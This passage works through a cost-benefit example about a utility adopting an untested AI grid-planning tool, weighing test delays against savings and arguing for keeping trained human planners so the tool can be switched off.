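Using the tool untested is slightly better on average than rejecting it, so delay has a cost. Waiting a year for a test result would cost only $25,000 on average, while a test that reliably distinguished the good version of the tool from the bad one would add $150,000 a year. In 750 simulated years, the good version would miss four or five contingencies and the bad one about 14, so the test would usually identify the version correctly if the simulator is realistic.

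A cautious early start risks little if the utility can switch the tool off after a bad month. But if it has already let go of the planners who could do the work by hand, it has to keep using the tool while somebody repairs it. Pendleton and colleagues expect AI to displace workers gradually and leave fewer chances for people to step in. A utility that starts early should therefore keep enough trained planners to run the grid without the tool, and count their salaries as part of the tool's cost. In the example, if keeping them costs more than $200,000 a year, the tool no longer saves money and is worth using only if it makes the grid safer.
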